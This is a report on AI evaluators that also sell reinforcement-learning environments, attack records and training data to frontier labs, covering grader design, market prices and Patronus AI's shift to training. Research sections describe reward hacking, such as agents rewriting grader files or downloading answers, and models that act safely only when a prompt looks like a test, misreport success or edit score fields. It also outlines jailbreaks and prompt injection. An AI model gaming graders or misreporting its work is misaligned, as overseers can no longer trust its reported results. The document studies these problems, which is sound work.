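# AI evaluation companies that also sell training material to frontier labs

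## How frontier models are trained and who tests them

Some companies that test advanced AI models also sell training material to frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This material includes simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks, records of successful attacks on models, programs that invent new attacks, and imitation computer networks for practising hacking. A company that sells it helps to change the same models it tests. Labs use outside test results when deciding whether to release a model, and governments and customers read them too, so it matters whether selling training material affects the testing. Most of the contracts are private. Documents support a few of the known facts, while others rest on what companies say about themselves or on inference.

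### Post-training and reinforcement learning environments

Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and it learns to predict text. Post-training is everything that comes after, and it shapes the model's skills and conduct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, describes several post-training techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples of the kind of work it should do. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and the developer rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from a check for correctness, which works well for mathematics and computer code.

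The same experts observe that gains in capability used to come mostly from making models larger, but since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is used. This shift has created a market for post-training material.

Much of this training material consists of RL environments. An RL environment is a simulated setting with tasks and a grader. A model attempts the tasks, and the developer trains it on its scores. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of the Airbnb website. The simulated setting consists of realistic listings, prices and filters, and the actions open to the model, such as clicking and typing. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates, and the grader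 checks the answer. After many scored attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that successful strategies become more likely. In a coding environment, the simulated setting is a software project with a bug, and the grader is a set of tests that should pass once the model has fixed the bug. People in the trade use "environment" and "task" rather loosely, and usually sell the two together.

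A grader is the program, rubric or model used to determine how well an attempt at a task succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, compares code, AI models and human experts as graders. Code is fast, cheap and objective, but it can fail a good answer that does not match the expected pattern. A model can judge open-ended work, but its scores vary from run to run and have to be checked against human judgement. Human experts are the best judges, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic also distinguishes what a model reports from what it has done. If a booking agent reports that it has reserved a flight, a good grader checks the database for the reservation. Because RL requires scores for very many attempts, automatic graders matter most for training.

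### Capability tests, red-teaming and cyber ranges

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. It has nearly the same parts as an RL environment: a task with defined success criteria, a setting in which the model acts, repeated attempts, and a grader. Labs publish the results in a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. Because labs write these cards themselves, it is fair to ask how transparent they are and how far outsiders can verify them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at a centre for AI security, compares cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on both points.

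Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stronger and weaker safeguards, describes a typical outside evaluation. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public AI research competition. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers.

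In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack a model to find inputs that make it break its rules. One common kind of attack, called a jailbreak, gets a model to help with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its user. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on the new model. The estimated rate of successful attack with 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

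A lab can use a successful attack both to score a model and for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it resists them. OpenAI trained Astra this way using its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. To test whether Astra also resisted unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from a different attacker model, whose output it had kept out of the training data.

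Some tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag tasks, which a person or model solves by hacking to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Others take place in a cyber range, an isolated imitation network where people or AI agents can practise hacking and defence or be tested on them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran such tests on Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic reported them in the model's system card alongside its own capability evaluations.

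### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic says it ran most evaluations of its September 2026 models in-house, and that outside testers' findings contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, likewise says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that developers may use outside assessment "where appropriate" to complement their own process.

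Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sort testers by their relation to the developer. The developer is the first party, its contractors are second parties, and evaluators outside both groups are third parties. Bommasani and colleagues credit third-party evaluation with scale and diversity, since thousands of people are willing to probe models and they come from many more backgrounds than a lab's staff. They also credit it with independence, which they tie to "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers".

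On that definition, many of the evaluators that labs describe as third parties are really second parties. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and that some decline. It adds that payment never depends on the results. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. The sample contract terms attached to the post call the assessor the "Supplier". None of this proves that payment has softened a finding, but readers can't tell from the label "third party" whether the developer pays the evaluator. The wider term "outside evaluator" is safer because it covers any organisation other than the developer that tests a model, whether or not the developer pays it.

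Bommasani and colleagues want labs to disclose whether they pay an outside tester and whether they restrict what the tester may reveal. They cite Epoch AI's testing of OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as a recent incident that showed the need for firmer norms.

Payment is only one source of dependence, however. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that can use its own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate its findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing power and access. The evaluator must also, under the paper's definition, be able to repeat its tests and continue its work over time. A government institute can fail to meet these conditions even if it takes no money from a lab. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5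 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI answered that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, so the public had to rely on the developer's account.

In late 2026, the outside evaluators of frontier models include government institutes, nonprofits and venture-funded companies. Government institutes in ten jurisdictions cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has changed its name and shifted its focus to the science of measurement. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British institute and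 its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both test frontier models in partnership with labs. The nonprofits include METR, which concentrates on how much work models can do on their own, and SecureBio, which tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The venture-funded companies include Irregular, which specialises in hacking, and Gray Swan. Unlike government institutes, companies with investors need growing revenue, so the commercial evaluators are the most likely to sell training material.

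Labs also buy testing less visibly, through data platforms. Anthropic uses these platforms to hire workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection, or judging which of two answers is better, is ordinary training work, while safety evaluation and adversarial testing can be used to measure a model. Anthropic does not disclose which platforms do which jobs, but its description shows that the labour markets for training and testing overlap.

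### One task, two uses

The markets for evaluations and training material overlap because a task with an automatic grader can serve as either a test or a training exercise. In both cases, the model gets the same simulated environment and instruction, and the grader produces the same kind of score. The developer just records the score when testing the model, but uses it to adjust the model's weights when training.

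METR, for example, tested Mythos 5.1 on a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun. According to Barber and Denain, Prime Intellect, a company that hosts RL environments, has offered bounties to people who build environments based on the same competition. When METR reported an impressive result, it said that the Claude models' training had plausibly been optimised for similar tasks. METR did not establish that it had, and nothing public connects Anthropic's training to the bounties. But an evaluator that cannot see the training data has no easy way to check whether the training was optimised for such tasks.

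Barber and Denain found that companies that sell environments do not always know what customers do with them. A lab may use an environment for reinforcement learning, for benchmarking, or to collect successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Dual revenue is income that a company receives from the same lab both for testing its models and for supplying material to train them. Payment for testing alone creates a conflict of interest, perhaps a serious one, but it is not dual revenue. Neither is income from training data if the company does no testing. An evaluator's findings often lead a lab to fix something. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, for example, credits the British and American government institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems. Reporting a weakness is part of testing, but an evaluator earns dual revenue if it also charges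 for the attacks, tasks or environments that the lab uses to train the weakness away. If a company builds a benchmark that the lab runs for itself, neither party may be able to say with confidence whether the sale was for testing or for training.

When a company sells a lab both evaluations and training material, the combined revenue could bias its evaluations. An evaluator that depends on a lab's testing fees already has a reason to keep the lab happy, and training sales would strengthen that reason if they brought in much more money. At environment startups, one employee told Barber and Denain, requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 to 20 times. This is one person's estimate about companies that mainly sell training material, and it may not hold for a firm that started out as a tester.

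Selling training material can distort an evaluator's test results even if the evaluator is honest. Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in training material, and it inflates scores. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose tasks the evaluator keeps from the developer and nobody uses for training. A firm that sells one set of tasks and keeps another for testing avoids outright copying, but its scores may still be inflated, because the same people may have designed both sets in the same style, and a model can learn that style.

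The remaining worry is that these firms' sales could speed up the development of dangerous abilities. A firm that knows how to build hacking tasks hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability also knows how to build good practice for it. How much its sales speed up development depends on what the lab would have done without them. Labs can buy from other vendors, and a founder told Barber and Denain that labs have lately been building more environments in-house. The effect also depends on what is sold. Records of attacks may do more for safety than for dangerous capability when a lab uses them to make a model resist manipulation, but a practice network for hacking could train an attacker as readily as a defender.

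## How a test becomes a training environment

Terminal-Bench measures how well AI agents work on the command line. Each task consists of an instruction, an isolated computer (a sandbox) in a particular state, and a script that checks the result. Its makers built it as a test. They were "surprised to see it used in unexpected ways", including reinforcement learning and the collection of attempts for supervised training, according to the *Motivation* for Harbor, the framework they built next. Harbor's task format suits both testing and training. It keeps the checking script out of the sandbox image, where an agent might read it, and allows partial scores as well as pass or fail, according to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*. *Harbor RL*, a training recipe from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows developers how to download Terminal-Bench 2.0 and train a model on it, with the test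 results as the reward.

### From a task to a weight update

In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the parts of a training environment in unusual detail. They built 5,465 environments across 223 business applications. Each environment has a starting state, a request, a grader and a reference solution. For example, the request might be to pay a month's approved invoices. The starting state includes an accounting system with decoy records that meet all but one of the conditions for payment. The agent has to find the payment rule, which is in a policy worksheet or an email. The grader checks that the right payments are in the database and that the agent hasn't changed the other records.

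Before using an environment, Jiang and colleagues check that its grader fails the untouched starting state and passes the state that the reference solution produces. They also delete steps from the reference solution to confirm that the grader detects missing work. Resetting the environment must restore the starting state exactly, or later attempts would begin with some of the invoices already paid.

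The model then attempts the task several times, always from the same starting state, and the grader scores each attempt. A score is hard to learn from on its own, because a pass on an easy task means little. Developers therefore often compare attempts at the same task with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization. A variant of it appears in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Both use the same formula for the "advantage" A of an attempt:

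A = (score − group mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The group mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73. Each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58.

The training algorithm uses these numbers to adjust the model's weights, making the words and actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Rare successes count for more. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. The K2 team trains only on what the model wrote, leaving out text its tools returned. It also averages over the length of each attempt, so that a long attempt doesn't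 outweigh a short one. The environment then resets, and the process starts again with the updated model.

In the second, simpler route, the developer keeps only the attempts that the grader accepts and uses them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, used it to build a set of about 800,000 examples.

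Jiang and colleagues used the same environments for supervised training and reinforcement learning (RL). For supervised training, a teacher model attempted each task eight times. Training Qwen3.6-27B on the accepted attempts raised its score on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, from 16.0% to 32.0%. RL raised the newer Qwen3.8-27B's score from 37.6% to 40.3%. The models started at very different levels, so these results don't show which method is better.

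Supervised training needs only one good attempt per task, while reinforcement learning (RL) needs several attempts that differ in quality. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to be more interested in supervised training, because large RL systems are hard to run.

### Tasks at the edge of a model's ability

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the group mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula then gives no usable advantage, so the K2 team discards the group, although the lab has already paid for the computing power to generate the attempts.

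*Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance that a group of attempts teaches the model nothing because they all pass or all fail. For G attempts at a task that the model passes with probability p, this chance is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, it is under 1% at a 50% pass rate, about 10% at a 25% pass rate, and about 85% at a 2% pass rate. More attempts help with hard tasks. With 64 attempts, the chance at a 2% pass rate falls to about 27%.

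Developers therefore filter tasks by difficulty. For *SWE-Universe* (2026), a very large collection of coding environments, researchers had the model attempt the tasks before training and removed those that were too easy or too hard. RL on the remainder raised a mid-sized Qwen model's score on a multilingual coding benchmark from about 32% to 42.0%. A task's difficulty also changes as the model improves. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that an unexpectedly high share of tasks gave no signal, and proposes temporarily skipping any task the model has passed on every attempt for several rounds.

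Buyers' preferences are roughly consistent with the mathematics, though they lean towards harder tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which sells training data and environments to labs, describes the ideal task as one the model fails on a single try but solves once or twice in 16. By the formula above, a task with a true pass rate of one in 16 would waste about a third of its groups of 16, far more than a task the model passes half the time. A likely reason to accept this waste is that a hard task stays useful for longer. One interviewee said labs may even want some tasks with a 0% pass rate, because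 these become learnable later in training.

Evaluators look for tasks of much the same difficulty as those used in RL training. A benchmark that every model passes, or every model fails, can't rank models or measure progress. One interviewee thought the best builders of training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". But an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities may also want tasks that no current model can do, as an early warning. Those tasks have no value for RL until some model starts to pass them, at which point a lab would want to buy them.

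A pass rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the task may be broken. The K2 team found that false zeros most often occurred because the reference solution and the grader shared a mistake, so the reference passed and every correct answer failed. The team now trusts a hard task only after an independent check of the expected answer. Jiang and colleagues use a diagnostic agent to examine failed attempts and separate hard tasks from faulty ones. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%. Evaluators need these checks too, because a broken task makes a model look less capable than it is.

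### What a test lacks as a training product

Most tests are too small to train on. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks. When the K2 team trained its flagship model on office work, it used 64 tasks, with 32 attempts at each, for a single weight update. At that rate, a set of 89 tasks would begin to repeat in the second update. Foody says that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor.

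Producing varied tasks is harder than producing many tasks. The K2 team had AI agents build 9,220 science tasks from research papers and online questions, and found that agents working in parallel on the same source kept producing the same few types of problem. In materials science, they drifted towards elastic tensors and Debye temperatures until each agent was given its own subfield. The team also varies the names of tools and the wording of prompts so that the model doesn't depend on one interface. A test normally keeps these fixed to make scores comparable.

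A few thousand good tasks may be enough for a narrow field. According to Foody, training the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks from Mercor's APEX Agents dataset, with about $500,000 of computing power, raised its score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody was describing a product his company sells, and Mercor also uses APEX Agents to rank models. He did not explain how Mercor separated the tasks used for training from those used for scoring, so contamination could account for part of the gain, though he also reported improvements on other benchmarks.

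Training also requires fast and reliable resets. An evaluator who runs a test once per model can put up with a slow setup, but an RL run may need thousands of sandboxes at once. The K2 team's main obstacle to scaling up was delays in assigning network addresses to new sandboxes. Crashes also matter more in training, because scoring a crashed attempt as a failure would teach the model to avoid whatever it had been doing at the time, even if it was correct. The team therefore drops a whole group of attempts if any of them fails for technical reasons.

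The remaining requirement is a grader that a model can't easily fool. Such a grader is easiest to build when success is unmistakable, as in a capture-the-flag task, where it only has to compare two pieces of text. Foody notes that cybersecurity depends less on human experts as graders because attacking and defending agents can test each other. For a slide deck or a legal memo, an expert has to write a rubric that covers many good answers and many possible mistakes. Mercor checks its rubrics by scoring ten attempts and having people and AI systems review the scores.

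### Reward hacking

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as a model raising the reward it trains on while its performance on the real objective falls. A flaw in a grader does limited damage in a test, where a model may never come across it. In training, the model makes a huge number of attempts, and if one exploits the flaw, the algorithm makes that behaviour more likely. The developer may not notice. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports experiments with a small neural network in which the grader's acceptance rate climbed while the share of correct answers eventually declined.

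Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. A model might search online for the solution, or look through a software project's later history for the fix. The K2 team ran into several such problems. Its agents originally had full control of the container in which the grader later ran, so an agent could replace the Python program that ran the grader or write its own reward file. The team also gave the sandboxes an access token so they could make more requests to GitHub, a code-hosting site. At first the token also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find task solutions. Graders that checked a fixed sample of cases would accept a lookup table of 25 memorised answers.

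The team now restricts the agent's permissions and checks every task. The reference solution must pass, while empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partially correct answers must score zero. An audit looks for ways to earn the reward without doing the work, and a second model reviews the finished task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes grading submitted code in a separate environment and using an AI judge to give zero reward to any solution that passed by cheating.

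Published tests often lack this protection. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) notes that one user read the source code of WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, and reported that its grader for deleting a record would also accept the deletion of unrelated records. The K2 team used an AI judge to audit its flagship model's 500 passes on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the judge flagged 24 of them as reward hacking. In one case, the model accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then found the benchmark's public repository and downloaded what it needed. Counting the flagged passes as failures lowered the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. An error of that size is tolerable in a test, but in a training run each of those passes would have earned a full reward.

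Random grading errors do less harm than consistent ones. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* reviews theoretical work suggesting that a noisy grader still teaches the right behaviour, as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But systematic false passes can stall training or make it collapse. In one study the paper cites, making half of the graders too permissive cut the model's true ability by 7 points.

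Graders that are too strict waste money. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that in SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks, every attempt scored zero in 20.7% of the groups of attempts. More than two-thirds of those groups were on tasks whose tests rejected good answers. A broken task can waste all the computing power a lab spends on it during RL, which Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates at about $2,400 per task, as Barber and Denain report.

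### When a flawed environment teaches bad conduct

Wasted computing power is the cheaper problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper by a team under Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests whether models pick up bad conduct from environments with loopholes that nobody has told them to exploit. The team built four "vulnerability games", which IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes:

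- In the first, the model received harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles. It learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely otherwise.
- In the second, it answered questions and reported whether its own answers were correct. When audits were rare, it learned to report success regardless of the truth.
- In the third, it wrote summaries for a reward based on how many word sequences they shared with a reference text. It learned to raise the overlap at the expense of useful, coherent summaries.
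- In the fourth, it submitted code in a file that also contained a score field. It learned to change the score instead of solving the task.

The team trained several kinds of model with RL, including models that reason step by step, and measured both how well they did the intended task and how often they cheated. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes. Their performance on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or improved as they did so, and in those cases a developer who watched only the performance scores would have missed the cheating.

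When the team used a cheating model's output for supervised training of another model, the second model also cheated more. In several cases, exploits learned through RL were more persistent than those learned this way. IBM's article presents the exploits as general skills that carry over broadly to new tasks, but the paper's abstract describes transfer in "structured but limited ways". Because the team planted the loopholes on purpose, its results show what a flawed environment can do to a model, but not how many commercial environments have such flaws.

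A November 2025 Anthropic study provides related evidence from a more realistic setting. Researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive and sabotage, as reported in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates the main effect in an open-source environment, finding that reward hacking made models more misaligned in other situations. Training in environments without the loophole reduced the problem. So did "inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable, so that it doesn't associate the behaviour with disobedience. The quality of the grader is therefore partly a safety matter for a lab that buys environments.

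### What the seller hands over

The main parts of a complete delivery are tasks, a grader, solutions and attempt logs. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes an automated system that produces all of these except the logs, packaging each task with its input files, a reference solution, a grader and settings in Harbor's format.

A lab that has the tasks and their simulated settings can run its own models on them as often as it likes. According to Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a developer can train on the same tasks with different tools and sandbox providers. A lab can also make new tasks from the ones it has bought. Jiang and colleagues started with 1,394 task outlines based on real business procedures and produced 3,400 more by swapping or adding parts.

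The grader turns attempts into rewards for reinforcement learning and identifies successful ones for supervised training. A lab that has the grader can also see exactly what it checks. If an evaluator uses the same grader in a private test, a model trained with it may have learned what the grader misses, even if the private tasks are new.

Reference solutions let a lab confirm that a task is possible and that the grader works. They can also serve as demonstrations, or help a model through tasks it would otherwise fail. The K2 team uses an AI adviser that compares a model's work with the reference solution and the hidden tests. When the model is about to submit a flawed answer, the adviser inserts a hint into the model's reasoning without revealing the solution. The resulting attempts become supervised training examples for tasks that models rarely solve unaided.

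Attempt logs are the easiest part to use. A lab can train on the successful ones without running a sandbox, and the failures help it judge difficulty and find broken graders. But logs lose value as models improve. *DeepSeekMath* compares training on a fixed set of attempts from the starting model with training on new attempts from the model as it learns. The two methods did about equally well at first, but training on new attempts later did clearly better. Training on logs can also teach a model another model's shortcuts, as IBM's experiments showed. An evaluator generates these logs every time it tests a model, so it may have training material to sell even if it keeps its tasks and grader private, unless its contract forbids the sale.

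## What labs pay, and which evaluation companies entered the market

An evaluator that sells training material enters a market with a few very large buyers and almost no published prices. Barber and Denain give the most detailed account. They interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing, and another four people checked the results. The interviewees, some of them from "neolabs" (younger and smaller developers), were anonymous, so the prices are what buyers and sellers chose to report, and outsiders can't check them against contracts.

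### Prices and contracts

Several interviewees put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. One founder thought $20,000 possible but rare, and that figure came up for especially complex software engineering tasks. Simulated settings cost extra. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported about $20,000 for a copy of a website, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. A copy like that can support hundreds of tasks, and if its price is spread over 300 of them, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

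Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A neolab researcher had seen some worth $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said seven figures or more was common. At the usual task prices, $1 million buys 500 to 5,000 tasks, about as many as Mercor's Brendan Foody said were enough to improve a model in one narrow field.

Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A seller therefore earns more from non-exclusive deals only if it can sell the same environment to more than four or five labs, and there aren't many more frontier labs than that. Exclusivity could also limit what an evaluator can test, because a lab that has paid for sole use of a task is unlikely to let the seller include it in a public ranking.

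Estimates of the whole market are weaker. Barber and Denain cite a news report that, as of September 2025, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Anthropic may have spent more or less than that. They also cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, so even $1 billion for environments would be a fairly small part of a lab's budget. Fortune (2026) puts the global reinforcement learning market at roughly $11.6 billion, but that category is presumably much wider than environments for frontier labs.

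The split of spending between training and testing is even harder to determine. Barber and Denain don't report one, and the startup employee's estimate of 10 to 20 training requests for every benchmark request is a ratio of requests, not dollars. If the average benchmark order were worth ten times as much as the average training order, the two kinds of work might bring in similar sums. If benchmark orders were smaller than training orders, training would make up an even larger share of revenue than the estimate suggests.

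### The environment sellers in 2026

Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year, and it had changed that much by late 2026. A person with knowledge of Fleet's fundraising told The Information that the two-year-old startup, which copies popular business software, had increased its annualised revenue from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million a few months later. Fleet calculates this figure by multiplying its last quarter's revenue by four, so it had brought in more than $15 million in three months. The same person said Fleet was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of about $750 million, up from less than $100 million in its previous round. The talks had not yet led to a deal, although the article's headline describes Fleet as reaching that valuation.

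Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, has nine employees. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, said the company was profitable, that four of the top five closed-source American labs were paying customers, and that its annualised revenue had passed "mid-eight figures". If that means about $50 million, annual revenue per employee is more than $5 million. Wu's figure extrapolates from quarterly revenue, which can swing a lot when a company has so few customers.

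Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 for an undisclosed price, four months after Deeptune raised $43 million. Foody had put his own money into that funding round and said afterwards that buying the company was "in a lot of ways the main motivation", according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications and was already selling environments to frontier labs and to Mercor. At the time, Mercor was in early talks about a valuation of around $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October.

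Two smaller companies raised money that summer. Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole firms, including their code, support tickets and email, announced $40 million across two rounds (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). HUD raised $16 million on June 30, according to the jobs site Simplify. HUD makes its own products and runs a marketplace, and more than 50 businesses use it to build environments, sell them to labs or train their own models, according to *HUD*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of its investors.

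These companies differ in how much testing they do. Deeptune's main business was practice environments. Fleet sells a product that customers use to do their own testing, according to *Fleet Harbor shifts from authoring to evaluation* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Customers run successive versions of an agent through the same environment, score the failures and turn the logs into new training data. Bespoke Labs says its environments are suitable for both training and testing agents.

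Halluminate and HUD come closer to being evaluators. In August 2026, Halluminate tested seven frontier models on 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions. Working deal professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks. In one, the agent had to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best average score was 51%. Agents left out required changes or relied on outdated information, and Halluminate's business is to build training environments around such weaknesses. HUD makes "RL training data and evals" for frontier agents and sells them to labs through its marketplace, according to its Y Combinator job advertisement, *Growth Lead*.

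Among these companies, HUD comes closest to offering labs both testing and training material, but no public record shows the same lab paying HUD, or any of the others, for both. Their tests measure how well models do office work, unlike the safety tests that labs commission before a release from companies such as Gray Swan and Irregular. Those two companies also sell training material, but in a different form.

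Some lab employees have also invested in several of these sellers. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested personally in Halluminate, according to Wu, and people at the same three companies have invested in Bespoke Labs. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, invested in Deeptune. It isn't public whether any of these investors influence what their employers buy.

### Patronus AI's move from testing to training

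Patronus AI has moved further from testing to training than any of the others. Two former Meta researchers, Anand Kannappan and Rebecca Qian, founded it in 2023. That September it launched a platform for automated evaluation and security, aimed at businesses that wanted to check a model before relying on it (Patronus AI, 2023). Qian told BigDATAwire that Patronus tested models on "inputs that the models have not seen" (*AI Needs a Third-Party Benchmark. Will It Be Patronus AI?*, 2023). This was a selling point because developers were training on public academic benchmarks, which made those benchmarks less useful for distinguishing between models. Some early customers called the company the "Moody's of AI", after the credit rating agency.

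Patronus's best-known test, *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), appeared two months later. It contains 10,231 questions about publicly traded companies, each with an answer and the evidence for it. The researchers tested 16 model configurations on 150 of the questions and checked all 2,400 answers by hand. GPT-4-Turbo, using a system that retrieved passages from company filings, answered incorrectly or refused to answer 81% of the questions. Patronus released the 150 questions publicly.

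In December 2025 Patronus launched a line of RL environments, which could also be used to evaluate agents (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Qian told VentureBeat that training and evaluation were no longer distinct: "Benchmarks have become environments." Patronus said training in its environments had raised task completion rates by 10% to 20% in areas including software engineering and customer service. Kannappan said revenue had grown 15-fold that year, largely because of the environments, but declined to give a dollar figure. He also said the new product had let Patronus "move higher up the stack" in whom it sold to, which meant selling to companies that build models as well as to companies that use them.

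Patronus AI (2026) announced a $50 million round in June, bringing its total funding to $70 million, and said that it worked with a majority of the leading frontier labs. Glenn Solomon, a partner at one of its investors, told The Next Web that virtually every frontier lab was a customer (*Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents*, 2026). In its June announcement, the company again reported revenue growth of more than 15-fold, this time over the past year. This period overlaps with the earlier one, so both figures may describe the same growth. Neither came with a starting revenue figure, so the company's size can't be worked out from them.

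Patronus has since left its original business. Its *FinanceBench* documentation describes the evaluation platform as "retired and no longer offered", and the company as a research lab that develops training data and simulated environments. A page about its partnership with the database company MongoDB (2024), updated in October 2026, also calls evaluation Patronus's "earlier work". In June, the company still described itself as a builder of evaluation systems as well as simulations.

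Solomon and Cahana (2026) give a reason for the change in *The Infrastructure Layer That Defines What Frontier AI Can Do*, which discusses their investment. They argue, in effect, that evaluation helps one customer at a time avoid a bad model, whereas environments improve the model itself and so benefit every application built on it. That may well be true, but it also suits them as investors, because the market for environments is growing much faster than the market for evaluation.

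The change reached FinanceBench too. Patronus AI, which once advertised questions no model had seen, says in *Introducing Generative Simulators* that "post-training teams in all major labs" now use the test as an environment. The claim is hard to interpret because Patronus doesn't name the labs or say whether they train on the questions or only score models with them. It is also unclear whether the labs use the 150 public questions or the full set, and whether they paid. The Patronus AI dataset page says the licence for the public questions forbids commercial use, so a lab that wanted to train a commercial model on them would have a reason to seek a separate agreement. Whether any lab did so is unknown. Patronus still offers FinanceBench as a public test, but a bank that uses it to compare models can't assume that the questions are new to the models.

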